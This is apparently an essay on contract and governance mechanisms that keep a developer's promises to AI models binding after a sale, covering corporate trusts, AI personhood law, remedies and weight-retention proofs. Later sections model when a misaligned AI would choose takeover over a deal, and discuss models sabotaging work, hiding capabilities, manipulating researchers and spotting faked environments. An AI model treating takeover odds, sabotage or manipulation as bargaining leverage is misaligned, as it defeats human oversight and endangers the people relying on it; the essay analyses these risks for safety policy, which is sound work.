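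Other people can also limit or remove the trust's powers. When loops examined the earlier charter, converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of shares. But Anthropic's 2023 announcement described "failsafe" provisions that let large enough majorities of shareholders change the trust without its trustees' agreement. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the 2026 filing to mean that the founders can overrule the trust with the employees' support. Employees hold a separate class of stock with votes on a few matters. Anthropic filed the trust agreement with its registration statement in October (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*), and anyone negotiating with Anthropic should check it.

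The trust has no stated duty to AI models. Anthropic's public purpose mentions only humanity, though its directors must also weigh the interests of what the filing calls "those materially affected" by its conduct. No court has read this phrase to include a model with morally relevant interests, though someone might argue that it does. Even a sympathetic trustee could lawfully conclude that selling or deleting an old model was better for humanity. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety, and neither kind of body ordinarily deals with the welfare of retired models.

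### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, has more direct control over its company's board. After the October 2025 restructuring, it owned about 26 percent of OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that runs the business, and held special shares with the sole power to appoint directors and the power to remove them. A merger needs the board's approval, so the Foundation can appoint directors who oppose one and remove those who support it.

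The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the restructuring because state law makes them responsible for supervising charities. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, said she would not object if the Foundation kept its power over the board, the company's directors considered only the mission on questions of safety and security, and the company gave her advance notice of significant changes to its governance. A buyer that wanted the Foundation to give up control would therefore have to persuade the Foundation and then answer to at least one attorney general. Buying shares from Microsoft or other investors would not avoid this, because those shares do not carry the right to appoint the board.

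In February 2025 a group led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for the assets of OpenAI's non-profit, and the board unanimously rejected the offer. This shows that the non-profit can resist a large sum of money, but it is weaker evidence of independence, because OpenAI's management also opposed the bid.

Most members of the Foundation's board also sat on the company's board after the restructuring, so it is hard to call the Foundation an outside check. Delaware's terms gave the Foundation a year to appoint at least two directors who did not sit on the company's board. One of them is the chair of its Safety and Security Committee, which can stop the release of a model, but that power does not help a model the company has already withdrawn.

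The Foundation's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Like Anthropic's trust, it has no stated duty to the models. The attorneys general protect its charitable purpose, so they would have no obvious ground for objecting if OpenAI sold GPT-4's weights for a fair price to a buyer that meant to delete them. A contract could give a model's consent right to either the Foundation or the trust, but the holder would have to expressly accept a duty to the model, and that duty would sometimes conflict with its existing mission.

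### Choosing, paying and replacing the holder

A professional trust company suits the narrow right because the work is mostly checking signatures, deposits and an auditor's report. It doesn't need to care about AI models, and it is likely to outlast any one employee. A full veto would require much more judgement, so a holder that cared about the model would be valuable. The proposed foundation for AI models might be one, though it could have its own conflict of interest if it also depended on the developer for money or access to models.

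The developer should fund the holder's fees in advance, because a new owner could stop annual payments or use them to encourage easy approvals. The parties can add the fees to the deposit. If the trust company charges $20,000 a year on top of storage costs, adjusted for inflation, 50 years of fees require about $630,000 at a 2 percent real return. The fee should be the same whether the trust company consents or refuses. The contract should also bar the trust company from taking other work from the developer or a bidder during a sale and for a few years afterwards, because a trust company hoping to manage a buyer's pension fund may go easy on that buyer even without a bribe.

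Money is only one source of influence. According to HeadTopics, Anthropic's trustees cannot sell the trust's share and have no financial interest in the company through it. But the company chose the original design and supplies much of the information the trustees must rely on. The trust company should therefore have the right to inspect the files with its own auditor and to speak to the engineers who maintain them.

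The developer can also weaken a guardian without removing it, by giving power to another party. Legal 500 reports that the first confidential draft of Anthropic's registration statement had no founder share and left control with the trust, while a later version gave the founders their 50.1 percent. There may be good reasons for that change, but a holder that relied on being the only body with a certain power would have lost that position. The contract should require the trust company's consent to any change in the developer's charter that would impair the trust company's rights.

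A vacancy can have a similar effect. Before Anthropic's listing, the trust had the right to fill four of the seven board seats, but when loops described the board in October 2026, one of the four had been empty since May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three elected by shareholders, and the chief executive could break most ties. In the running example, the contract should name a replacement for the trust company that takes over automatically if the first one resigns, closes or misses two annual inspections in a row. If both are gone, an outside body, such as a court or a named university, should choose the next holder. Neither the developer nor a buyer should have a vote, although either should be able to ask that body to remove a holder for dishonesty or persistent neglect.

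## Who can enforce the clauses and what a court will order

The trust company needs its own right to sue if a buyer closes the deal without its consent or deletes the weights afterwards, because the model cannot sue. A court must also be willing to grant a remedy to a plaintiff that may have lost nothing itself.

### Why the model cannot sue

No American court is known to have treated an AI system as a legal person. The most relevant recent appeal is the D.C. Circuit's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, had tried to register a copyright in a picture, listing his "Creativity Machine" as its only author. Judge Millett held that the Copyright Act requires a human author, partly because machines own no property and lack the legal capacity to sign a transfer. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026 (Bomboy 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial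 intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). The ruling interprets a copyright statute and doesn't decide who can hold a contractual right, but it offers no support for the argument that an AI system can.

Some states have passed laws denying AI legal personhood. Under the Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024), no governmental entity may grant legal personhood to artificial intelligence or recognise it as a legal person, and the definitions in the Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) include courts among governmental entities. In April 2026, Tennessee enacted a law that excludes AI, software and machines from the definition of "person" throughout the state's code, according to FastDemocracy's record of the bill, which was introduced in 2025. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine states that have introduced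 or enacted similar laws, none with an expiry date. A Kentucky legislator has since proposed another, according to *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026).

The Kentucky proposal would also stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability, and the sponsor of Oklahoma's bill wanted to stop companies from blaming accidents on their software. A contract between a developer and a trust company doesn't conflict with that aim, because both parties are legal persons and the developer is accepting a duty.

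Animal cases suggest that a representative could not sue in the model's name the way an adult can sue for a child. In *Naruto v. Slater* (2018), an animal rights group sued over photographs that a macaque had taken of itself. According to the Animal Legal & Historical Center's summary, the federal appeals court refused to let the group act as the animal's "next friend", someone who sues for a person unable to do so. The court accepted that a statute could authorise suits in an animal's name, but held that the Copyright Act did not. ABA Journal reports that in January 2025 the Colorado Supreme Court rejected a petition to free five elephants from a zoo because an elephant is not a person and so has no standing to bring such a petition.

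### The holder's own claim

The trust company avoids this problem by suing on a promise made to it. Under section 305(1) of the Restatement, a promisor owes a duty to the promisee, the party it made the promise to, even if it owes a similar duty to a beneficiary. Maine's highest court applied this rule in *Hawkins v. Gilbo* (1995), in which William had promised Nancy that he would pay for Keith's education.

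The trust company should sign in its own name. If it signed only as the model's agent, a buyer could argue that the model can't make contracts and so can't have an agent, which would mean the developer had promised nothing to anyone.

It should also choose a state court. Federal courts hear only plaintiffs who have suffered a concrete injury, and federal appeals courts in Chicago and New Orleans have held that a breach of contract that harms nobody is not enough. A federal court might therefore dismiss a trust company's suit over deleted files. The federal rule does not bind state courts, though some apply a similar one.

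### Could the model be a third-party beneficiary?

People who never signed a contract can sometimes enforce it. The textbook chapter *Third-Party Rights* defines an intended beneficiary as a third person whom the parties mean to benefit and who may assert a right under their contract. The model in the running example fits this description except that it is not a person.

In Utah the obstacle may be absolute. In its complaint challenging the state's law, the Nonhuman Rights Project (2025) argued that the law stops courts from recognising any legal right in a nonhuman entity. The group has a reason to read the law broadly, since a broader law is easier to attack. The statute defines legal personhood partly as the rights and obligations "of an individual", and a court might decide that a single contractual right does not amount to personhood. Davis, in *NhRP argues Utah court must allow H.B.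 249 lawsuit to proceed*, points out that Utah already treats pets like legal persons, but only to ensure that money left for their care is spent on it. The lawsuit was still pending in June 2026, according to The Regulatory Review.

The law on who can own property can change. As Millett noted in *Thaler*, married women in the nineteenth century could write works eligible for copyright but could not own the copyrights. A long-term contract can allow for such a change with one sentence, which places no burden on the developer now, making the model an intended beneficiary as soon as the governing law permits it. Until then, the contract could also name a person or institution as a beneficiary, such as a university that wants to study the model later.

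### What deleted weights are worth

The trust company can sue for the $2 million like any other creditor, because the developer owes it the money. The people in Nardo's scheme can sue for theirs in the same way.

The storage promise is much harder to value. Contract damages compensate the plaintiff's own loss, and the court in *Hawkins v. Gilbo* held that a promisee cannot recover the beneficiary's loss. If another copy of the weights exists, the trust company can claim the cost of having a custodian store it. If the last copy is gone, there is nothing to store and the trust company has lost no money, so a court would probably award a nominal sum, often one dollar. The trust company could ask for the cost of training the model again, but that would produce a different model, and courts seldom award repair costs far out of proportion to the plaintiff's loss.

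*Crispo v. Musk* (2023), a Delaware case about Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter, raised a similar difficulty. The Court of Chancery reasoned that a company whose buyer walks away cannot claim the premium its shareholders would have received, because the company itself never expected to receive it. The legislature changed that result for merger agreements in 2024, but nobody has made a similar change for contracts to store files.

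The simplest solution is an agreed sum, provided that it survives the rule against penalties. One advantage of using the $1.57 million estimated earlier for 50 years of storage is that the parties can show how it was calculated. Under section 361 of the Restatement, a court can order performance even if the contract names a sum. But a buyer may argue that paying the sum entitles it to delete the weights, so the contract should expressly say that it does not.

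### Ordering the developer to perform

A court can order a party to do what it promised, a remedy called specific performance. It usually does so only if money would be inadequate, for example because the damages would be nominal.

The classic case is *Beswick v Beswick*, decided by Britain's House of Lords in 1967. Peter Beswick, a coal merchant, transferred his business to his nephew, who promised to pay him a weekly sum for life and then £5 a week to his widow. After Peter died, the nephew made one payment and stopped. English law at the time did not let the widow sue for herself, but she was also the administrator of Peter's estate, which could enforce the promise. Most of the judges thought the estate's own damages would be nominal, and the court ordered the nephew to pay the widow what he had promised. Lord Reid wrote that the law would be "sadly deficient" if it recognised a right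 but gave no means of enforcing it.

American law reaches the same result through section 307 of the Restatement, which lets either the promisee or an intended beneficiary seek specific performance of a duty owed to the beneficiary. Williston justified this in *The Law of Contracts* by arguing that ordinary damages are inadequate for such promises and that the promisee and the beneficiary both have an interest in performance.

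The developer owes the duty to the trust company as well as to the model, and the reason for ordering performance is the same. This weakens an objection a buyer could raise, that section 307 assumes a beneficiary who has rights and a model has none. Page's *The Law Of Contracts* describes a man who promised to bring up another man's infant daughter as his own and then had her committed to a county asylum for paupers. The father could sue, although Page notes that courts disagreed about such claims. Unlike a model, the girl was a legal person. Naming a university as a second beneficiary would remove most of the doubt.

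Before ordering a party to perform a contract, Delaware courts require clear and convincing evidence that the contract is valid, a plaintiff who is ready to perform its own side, and a balance of fairness in favour of the order. They are also reluctant to issue orders they would have to supervise for years. Fifty years of secure storage would need that supervision, but delivery of one working copy to a custodian could be finished in a week. A contract that also requires delivery therefore gives the court something easier to enforce.

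### Stopping a deletion in time

A full trial may take a year or more, and a file can be deleted in minutes. The trust company will therefore need a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that preserves the position until trial, and perhaps a restraining order within a day or two. Courts in Delaware and New York ask whether:

- the plaintiff is likely to win at trial;
- it will suffer irreparable harm without the order;
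- that harm outweighs the harm the order would do to the defendant.

Federal courts also consider the public interest.

Deleting the last copy of the weights would cause irreparable harm, because no replacement can be bought. The buyer's best reply is that the trust company would not be the one harmed. To counter this, the contract should state that the trust company agreed to act in order to see the weights preserved, and that their loss would cause it irreparable harm. Delaware courts often accept such a statement, though they can disregard it if the facts plainly contradict it. Courts elsewhere tend to treat it as one piece of evidence.

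The harm must also be imminent and not speculative, which Ben & Jerry's board failed to show. A trust company that merely distrusts the buyer would probably fail too. It would have a stronger case if it had a document showing that the weights are due for deletion, or if the buyer had failed to prove within the 30 days the contract allows that a usable copy exists.

The balance of harms depends on what the trust company asks for.

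| Order requested before trial | What it costs the other side | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Do not delete or alter the weights | Storage and security costs | Good, if deletion is imminent |
| Deliver an encrypted copy to a custodian | Loss of exclusive control | Lower, because the order changes the existing position |
| Do not close the sale until the buyer signs the undertaking | Possibly the whole deal | Lowest, unless the breach is clear and closing would put the weights out of reach |

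Delaware judges rarely order a party to take a positive step before trial unless the important facts are undisputed. The plaintiff must also usually post a bond to cover the defendant's losses if the injunction turns out to be wrong. The bond might be a few thousand dollars for an order to keep some files. But if the trust company tried to block a sale that would make the parties $500 million better off, as in the earlier example, they could ask for a bond it could never afford. The trust company should normally ask for the files to be kept and let the sale go ahead.

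Once a court makes the order, deleting the weights is contempt, punishable by fines or imprisonment. The order can also bind anyone who knows of it and acts together with the developer, including a buyer.

Another legal duty may override the promise. A New York law on chatbots and children, signed on 28 October 2026, lets courts order companies to delete unlawfully collected data and any AI models trained on it, according to El Cronista's *NY bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids*. A developer under such an order would generally be excused from storing the model. The contract can still require the developer to tell the trust company about the case early enough for the trust company to be heard, and can keep the $2 million payable.

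### Suing a buyer that induces a breach

Even if the buyer in an asset sale has signed nothing, the trust company may have a claim against it in tort, the law of civil wrongs, for inducing the developer to break its contract. New York's highest court listed the elements in *Lama Holding v. Smith Barney* (1996):

- a valid contract between the plaintiff and someone else;
- the defendant's knowledge of that contract;
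- intentional procurement of a breach, without justification;
- an actual breach;
- damage to the plaintiff.

Such claims can lead to very large awards. In 1985 a Texas jury, applying New York law, awarded the oil company Pennzoil more than $10 billion because Texaco had induced Getty Oil to abandon an agreement with Pennzoil. Texaco filed for bankruptcy and eventually settled for $3 billion.

The buyer's knowledge of the contract is the easiest element to establish, because the trust company can send every known bidder a copy of the relevant terms. The contract's confidentiality clause should allow that. Whether there is a breach depends on how well the contract is drafted. Roche's purchase of BioVeris broke no promise to Meso, so a claim that Roche had induced a breach would have failed too. The trust company must also show that the buyer caused the breach. If the developer had already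 decided to delete the weights and the buyer merely failed to object, the buyer did not induce the breach.

Whether a buyer can justify inducing a breach depends heavily on timing. New York's highest court held in *White Plains Coat & Apron v. Cintas* (2007) that a competitor's ordinary wish for profit is not a justification. The same reasoning should apply to an outside bidder that makes exclusive possession of the weights a condition of its offer. After closing, the buyer owns the developer and has a legitimate interest in how it spends money. Courts give a parent considerable freedom to direct its subsidiary's decisions, including a decision to break a contract, unless the parent acts in bad faith. The trust company's best evidence will therefore usually come from the negotiations before closing.

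Damage is again the weak element, because the trust company may have lost nothing it can price, whereas Pennzoil had lost a share of a billion barrels of oil. The agreed sum binds only the developer, though a court might use it as a guide to the loss. The claim is probably most valuable while the weights still exist, because it gives the trust company grounds to seek an injunction against the buyer as well. It may also give the trust company some bargaining power. American Bottling's similar claim against Coca-Cola was due to go to a jury when BodyArmor's dispute settled.

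### Bargaining the promise away

A buyer may find it cheaper to negotiate than to litigate. The two parties to a contract can amend it, waive parts of it or release each other, and after the sale the buyer decides for one of them. A clause forbidding amendments would not prevent this, because the parties can change that clause like any other, as Judge Benjamin Cardozo explained in 1919.

If the contract has a third-party beneficiary with legal rights, section 311 of the Restatement limits this freedom. According to the textbook chapter *Third-Party Beneficiaries*, the parties may change or cancel the benefit until the beneficiary has sued on the promise, relied on it to her detriment, or agreed to it at a party's request. The contract can also forbid changes without her consent from the start. States have differed on when the beneficiary's right becomes fixed. Illinois used to treat it as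 fixed immediately, and Williston had compared a release without the beneficiary's consent to taking back a gift. The Illinois Supreme Court adopted section 311 in *Olson v. Etheridge* (1997) because the old rule restricted freedom of contract too much, according to Casebriefs.

None of this helps the model directly. The model might "agree" to the promise in a conversation, or stop sabotaging its developer's work because it relied on the promise, but neither act will count in a court that does not recognise the model as a beneficiary. A university named as beneficiary could use section 311. It should agree to the promise in writing, at the developer's request, on the day of signing, so that nobody can later dispute whether its right was fixed.

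Making a second organisation a full party is safer still. Page states the rule that two parties to a three-party agreement cannot modify it to the third's prejudice. An approver that has signed the contract therefore doesn't have to prove that it relied on anything. The clause might read:

> **Changes and releases.** An amendment, waiver, release or settlement that reduces the developer's duties takes effect only if the holder and the approver named in Schedule 5 both sign it, and only 90 days after the holder has sent it to the named successor holder and every beneficiary. The approver is a party to this contract and may enforce it. Delay in using a right does not waive it. The holder alone may agree to changes that add to the developer's duties.

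The notice period gives someone time to go to court before the change takes effect. It also outlasts many closing deadlines, which makes a hurried release less useful to a buyer. The no-waiver sentence about delay helps, but courts sometimes find that a party has waived even a clause like this by its conduct. All three parties could cancel the whole arrangement together, and over 50 years they may need to, for instance if keeping the weights becomes dangerous.

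If the holder owns its contractual rights as a trustee, trust law also lets a court set aside a release that breaches the trust, provided the buyer knew of the breach when it obtained the release. But someone with legal standing must challenge the release, and the model has none. Buck Shlegeris, commenting on *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, wanted legal recourse against trustees who betray an AI system's interests. Many states let the trust document or a court appoint a person to enforce a trust that has a purpose but no human beneficiary, and the approver could also take that role.

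Under Nardo's scheme of separate contracts, a release by one person leaves the others' claims intact, but each of them can settle alone.

### If the developer becomes insolvent

Clauses that work when a solvent developer is sold may fail in an American bankruptcy. Section 365 of the Bankruptcy Code (11 U.S.C. § 365) applies to contracts under which both sides still have significant duties, as the developer and the trust company do. Section 365(e) generally prevents the trust company from ending or changing such a contract merely because the developer is insolvent or has filed for bankruptcy. Section 365(f) generally lets the developer's estate transfer the contract to a buyer despite an anti-assignment clause, if the buyer gives adequate assurance that it will perform. Both rules have exceptions, including for contracts that other law makes non-transferable, such as many patent licences.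 The estate can also reject the contract, which counts as a breach and usually leaves the trust company with an unsecured claim worth a fraction of its face value. A court may also let the estate sell the weights free of other people's interests in them. Money already in an irrevocable trust and an encrypted copy of the weights already with a custodian are much safer, if the developer delivered them well before it got into financial difficulty.

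## Whether the clauses make a promise more credible, and the case against binding buyers

The clauses cost a developer money and may put off some buyers, so they need to make a real difference to whether a promise survives a sale. A simple formula gives a first estimate:

> *K* = (1 − *s*) × *d* + *s* × *b*

*K* is the chance that the model gets what the developer promised, and *s* is the chance of a sale before the promise is due. The chance that the developer keeps the promise if there is no sale is *d*, and the chance that the buyer keeps it after a sale is *b*.

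Nobody has data on promises to AI models, so the figures here are invented. If the chance of a sale is 40 percent, the developer is 90 percent reliable and the buyer is 30 percent reliable, *K* is 66 percent. If the clauses raise the buyer's reliability to 70 percent, *K* rises to 82 percent. The 16-point gain is the chance of a sale multiplied by the 40-point increase in the buyer's reliability.

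A 40 percent chance of a sale over ten years corresponds to about 5 percent a year. The table uses that rate for other periods and keeps the developer at 90 percent.

| Situation | Chance of a sale | Buyer's reliability, without and with clauses | *K* without | *K* with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment due in ten years | 40% | 30%, 70% | 66% | 82% |
| Payment due in one year | 5% | 30%, 70% | 87% | 89% |
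| Storage for 50 years | 92% | 30%, 70% | 35% | 72% |
| Ten years, with a buyer that would probably keep the promise anyway | 40% | 85%, 90% | 88% | 90% |
| Ten years, with clauses that nobody funds or enforces | 40% | 30%, 35% | 66% | 68% |

The clauses add very little if performance is due soon, if the likely buyers are trustworthy, or if the clauses are too weak to change a buyer's behaviour. They matter most for storage, because at this rate a sale within 50 years is nearly certain. The storage row is probably too optimistic, since it allows for only one sale and assumes that the developer is as reliable over 50 years as over one year.

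A developer could instead offer more than the $2 million payment. A 66 percent chance of $2.48 million has the same expected value as an 82 percent chance of $2 million. Redwood Research makes the general point that a higher payment can make up for low credibility, but warns that an implausibly high offer is itself hard to believe. If the model's goal is to exist later, no extra payment makes up for lost weights.

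### When the difference matters to a model

A developer that is paying for cooperation needs the model to behave differently because of the promise. *A Very Simple Model of AI Dealmaking* treats credibility as the probability, in the AI's own estimation, that humans will try to pay if they remain in control and judge that it complied. An AI that cares only about its goal complies when this probability exceeds a threshold. If nobody risks mutual destruction, and humans could achieve the goal as well as the AI could after taking power, the threshold is:

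> *τ* ÷ [(1 − *f*) − (1 − *τ*) × (1 − *c*)]

Here *τ* is the chance that an attempted takeover succeeds, *f* is the chance that inspectors wrongly fail a compliant AI, and *c* is the chance that they catch a defiant one.

Suppose *f* is 10 percent and *c* is 90 percent. Redwood's proposal concerns AI systems with at most about a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control of the future. A promise is enough for these systems if they think it has more than about a 1.2 percent chance of being kept, so 66 percent is ample. If a takeover has more than about an 89 percent chance of success, even a certain promise is not enough. Raising credibility from 66 to 82 percent changes the decision only if the AI's chance of success is between about 57 and 71 percent, and a takeover risk that high is a more urgent problem for the developer than its successor clause.

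The clauses matter more if the payment is small compared with what the AI wants. If the payment is only one-sixtieth as likely as a takeover to achieve the AI's goal, the threshold for an AI with a 1 percent chance of taking over rises to about 75 percent, and the clauses would then change its decision.

A sale can also affect the inspections, because a buyer that wants to avoid paying has a reason to fail compliant models. If its inspectors failed 95 percent of compliant models but only 90 percent of defiant ones, a weak AI would have a better chance of payment by misbehaving, and a more credible promise would strengthen that incentive. An independent auditor may therefore be as important to the deal as the buyer's signature.

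Real AIs do not act on calculation alone, and the same model allows for promise-keeping habits learned from human text, which could make an AI less inclined to cheat on a credible deal whatever the odds. The evidence for this is thin. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood and Kyle Fish of Anthropic let Claude 3 Opus object to tasks, in some cases offering up to $4,000 for causes it chose. Claude took the deal more than 75 percent of the time, and the researchers donated $4,000. But the money changed its behaviour no more than the chance to take its objection to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare.

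A model may also not want what the clauses protect. In Meditations on Digital Minds, Saad compares keeping a model's weights to keeping a dead person's DNA, which would not bring that person back even if someone used it to create a flourishing genetic double. Saad thinks the comparison holds even though weights, unlike DNA, encode psychology, because a perfect psychological double in a distant galaxy would not be you either. An AI that reasons this way would gain nothing from a buyer's duty to store its weights. Saad suggests asking models about this in their retirement interviews. In his own conversations, instances of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 said they would rather have their weights modified than preserved exactly. Such answers may be unreliable, but a developer should ask a model before signing a 50-year storage contract on its behalf.

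### A contract that the model cannot check

Mikhail Samin, commenting on *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, objected that an AI can hardly verify that the developer signed a real contract and isn't faking its environment. Developers control most of what a model sees, and they can implant some false beliefs by training it on invented documents. If a model assigns a 50 percent chance to the contract being fake, and a fake promise is worthless, its confidence in the promise falls from 66 to 33 percent without the clauses and from 82 to 41 percent with them, so the clauses add only 8 points instead of 16.

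*Strategy-stealing argument against AI dealmaking* develops this worry into an argument that a rational developer would never make an honest deal. It has four premises:

1. For every honest offer, there is a fake that the AI cannot distinguish from it.
2. The AI therefore behaves the same way in response to either.
3. The fake costs less.
4. If the AI's behaviour is the same, the developer should choose the cheaper option.

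An AI that follows this reasoning will disbelieve every offer, so even the fakes stop working.

The first premise is doubtful in practice. One commenter cites a test in which the word "the" in an instruction about unread emails made Claude Sonnet 4.5 suspicious. Someone who has never negotiated a real agreement is likely to make similar slips when inventing one. The second premise depends on the first. Another commenter disputes the third, arguing that a convincing fake may take many attempts and that a model that detects the lie may secretly spoil its work. The fourth leaves out everyone else who may discover the deception, including later models. A developer that expects to make many deals has a reason to keep its word, though a record of small payments may not persuade a model when the stakes are much higher.

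A contract with an outside holder helps with the first and third premises. The trust company, the bank, the auditor and the custodian can each confirm that the contract exists, and a developer that faked it would have to keep all four confirmations consistent. But this only helps a model that can contact them. Nardo admitted to having no clever solution to this problem, but distinguished "tight" deployments, in which the developer filters and edits everything the model receives, from "loose" ones, in which the model uses the internet freely. An email from a known person is easy to fake, though a video call is harder. Loose deployment also makes a model harder to supervise, and Nardo did not think developers should loosen their controls just to make deals more believable.

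According to Transformer, Lukas Finnveden, Mia Taylor and Max Dalton have proposed that developers adopt formal honesty policies. Genuine offers would carry a credible "honest" tag, and developers would compensate models they had deceived in safety tests. If the developer is sold, however, the buyer acquires the tag too and could attach it to a lie. An outside body should therefore control the tag, and the buyer should have to adopt the policy before using the tag.

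The staging objection applies to promises meant to change a model's behaviour. A developer may also want to preserve weights for research, or in case the model has interests of its own, and those reasons hold whether or not the model believes the promise.

### Slow courts and trusted people

Josh Snider objected to Nardo's scheme because he thought an AI takeover would probably happen before a court could settle a dispute. He proposed leaving disputes to a future superintelligent AI, which he hoped would be aligned with human values. His criticism is strongest against claims for damages, since the sellers of Auris waited almost seven years for their judgment. It is much weaker against arrangements in which a bank already holds the money or a custodian already has a copy of the weights. His alternative also has a problem after a sale, because the buyer might own the AI that decides the dispute.

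Another commenter, Raphael Roche, doubted that an AI would expect fair treatment from human courts in a dispute with humans. A contract with a trust company partly addresses this concern, since both sides in court would be ordinary legal persons. Roche also thought an AI would notice how often people with good contracts still have to sue, a problem that drafting cannot solve.

Nardo came to think that most of the credibility would come from particular people keeping their promises, not from legal or cryptographic mechanisms. This is plausible, since a holder who would quietly betray the model can defeat almost any contract. But trusted people at the developer lose their authority when it is sold. A clause can preserve an outside person's power to inspect the weights or collect the money after everyone at the developer has left. Over 50 years the holder will also need successors the model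 has never heard of, and the model will have to rely on the method of choosing them.

Trusted people must also be able to do the job. Raemon, another commenter, expected only three to five of Nardo's sixteen illustrative names to be capable of all of it, including judging when it would be safe to pay an AI. The commenter eggsyntax suggested having an escrow agent hold the money while the trusted people decide whether the AI has met the conditions. The trusted people would then not be tempted to keep it, but the developer would have to pay in advance.

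### Deals that finish before a sale

Work in 2026 on deals with misaligned AIs divided the barriers into three groups:

- **Too little to gain.** The people at the table may lack the authority to offer what the AI wants, or the AI may have nothing worth the price.
- **The AI's doubts about humans.** It may suspect a fake, fear that people will later take its property, or expect them to break the promise once they have what they wanted.
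- **Humans' doubts about the AI.** Different instances may not honour the same deal, and people may be unable to check the work they paid for.

These factors roughly multiply, so a generous offer can make up for some distrust, but a deal fails if any factor is zero. Suppose a risk-neutral AI would accept $75 if payment were certain, and the developer will promise at most $100. At 66 percent credibility, the AI needs a promise of about $114, so there is no deal. If the clauses raise credibility to 82 percent, it needs about $91, and a deal is possible. The clauses would be unnecessary if the AI would accept a certain $20, and insufficient if it wanted a certain $90.

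The same work favours deals that both sides can complete and verify soon, with payments that nobody can easily take back. Such a deal doesn't need a successor clause if it takes only a week. For example, an AI might reveal a hidden sabotage technique that engineers can test that day, and receive computing time for a project it chose.

Even under that advice, the clauses are still needed to protect storage, which cannot be completed early, and payments that have to wait. Some payments must wait because people may need years and better tools to check an AI's work, and because paying a misaligned AI too soon could be dangerous. Raemon thought people should not pay until they could reliably detect AIs doing catastrophic things. Prefunding reconciles the two sides' interests, since the developer gives up the money at once and the AI's representative receives it later. The remaining clauses then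 only have to preserve the evidence, keep the judge independent and stop a buyer from changing the conditions. They cannot stop a government from confiscating the fund, and an AI might fear that more than it fears any buyer.

### Checking that the weights still exist

A method called proof of retention would let outsiders notice if a buyer deleted old weights. When the developer archives the weights, it divides the file into blocks, computes a short tag for each and publishes a fingerprint of the archive. At regular intervals, for example once a month, a public random number selects some of the blocks. The developer or a later owner combines those blocks and their tags into a short answer that anyone can check against the fingerprint without seeing the file.

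Nobody knows in advance which blocks the number will select, so an owner cannot prepare the answers and then delete the file. If 1 percent of the blocks were missing, a check of 460 random blocks would detect the loss about 99 percent of the time. A published checksum is much weaker evidence, because an owner can repeat it after deleting the file. The contract could treat a missed or failed proof as a failure to show a usable copy, which would let the trust company act within weeks.

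The method has important limits:

- An owner could register a file of zeros and faithfully keep it, so an auditor must first confirm that the file is the real model.
- A valid proof does not show that anyone still has the decryption key, or the software needed to run the model.
- It does not show how many copies exist, or whether the buyer has retrained one.
- A failed proof may arrive only after the last copy is gone.

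Because proof of retention creates no new copy for thieves to steal, it is easier for a developer to accept than giving a copy to a custodian, but it also provides no backup. It would work mainly as a deterrent, so it would most improve the behaviour of a buyer that cares about its reputation.

### Leverage over people

In a comment on Nardo's proposal, Stephen Fowler argued that this whole line of research is probably bad for humanity. He feared that it makes credible blackmail more likely, and that prominent researchers and public figures would come to feel obliged to a non-human entity. He expected the benefits to go to the models best at manipulating people. He also worried that individual researchers would start negotiating with misaligned AIs on their own.

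In reply, a commenter named "the gears to ascension" thought that people owe something to current models, as they do to each other and to animals. Another, Knight Lee, wanted promises to influence mainly the far future, after the danger has passed, and not decisions that affect whether humans stay in control. Lee conceded that Fowler's point about individual negotiators made net harm much more plausible, but still thought the idea was probably beneficial. A third, ACCount, compared deals to a pressure valve because they give a cornered AI an alternative to sabotage or escape.

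Binding buyers makes Fowler's worry more serious in one respect. If a model has manipulated a developer into a bad promise, a new owner might be the first person willing to cancel it, which the clauses are meant to prevent. The best protection is to keep the obligation narrow. A fixed payment and a duty to store files give the model's representative little influence over how the buyer runs the company, unlike a veto over training or deployment.

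The clause on changes set out earlier also needs an amendment. It requires the approver's signature to reduce the developer's duties, but the holder alone can agree to increase them. A persuasive model could talk the developer's staff into increases, so the approver and the developer's board should have to sign those too. Requiring board approval for the original contract would also address the problem of a researcher negotiating alone.

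### Weights that ought to be destroyed

Häggström's objection is that a developer may have to destroy weights that turn out to be dangerous. In *On model weight preservation*, he argues that a developer might discover the danger only after promising to keep the model, because tests before release cannot be trusted to find every dangerous capability. This is partly because a capable model may hide what it can do.

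He also rejects one of Anthropic's reasons for the promise, that models facing retirement may behave dangerously. He argues that if people must adopt a policy to avoid provoking an AI, they should not have built and deployed that AI. This is a good argument for caution about building such systems, but it is less helpful to a developer that already has one. He accepts that the possible welfare of models deserves some precaution, and that the arguments for preservation together make a considerable case.

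A commenter on *On model weight preservation* proposed keeping dangerous weights isolated, offline and encrypted, much as governments keep smallpox samples, so that researchers could study what went wrong. Häggström agreed that this might sometimes make sense, but said that people should weigh the benefits against the risk of theft when the case arises, without an earlier promise distorting their judgement.

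The promise can allow for such cases, and Saad replied that safety exceptions would make it more credible. A model has good reason to doubt that people would keep weights they believed could cause a catastrophe, so an exception for that case makes the rest of the promise easier to believe, provided that nobody can use it for ordinary inconvenience.

After a sale, the buyer has a motive to interpret the exception too broadly. Suppose the clauses have raised the buyer's reliability to 70 percent, but the buyer alone decides when the exception applies and wrongly invokes it in half the cases in which it would otherwise have kept the promise. The buyer's reliability falls to 35 percent, and the overall chance that the promise is kept falls from 82 to 68 percent, almost as low as it was without the clauses. Anthropic's exception for "extreme cases" has this weakness because it does not specify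 who decides when it applies.

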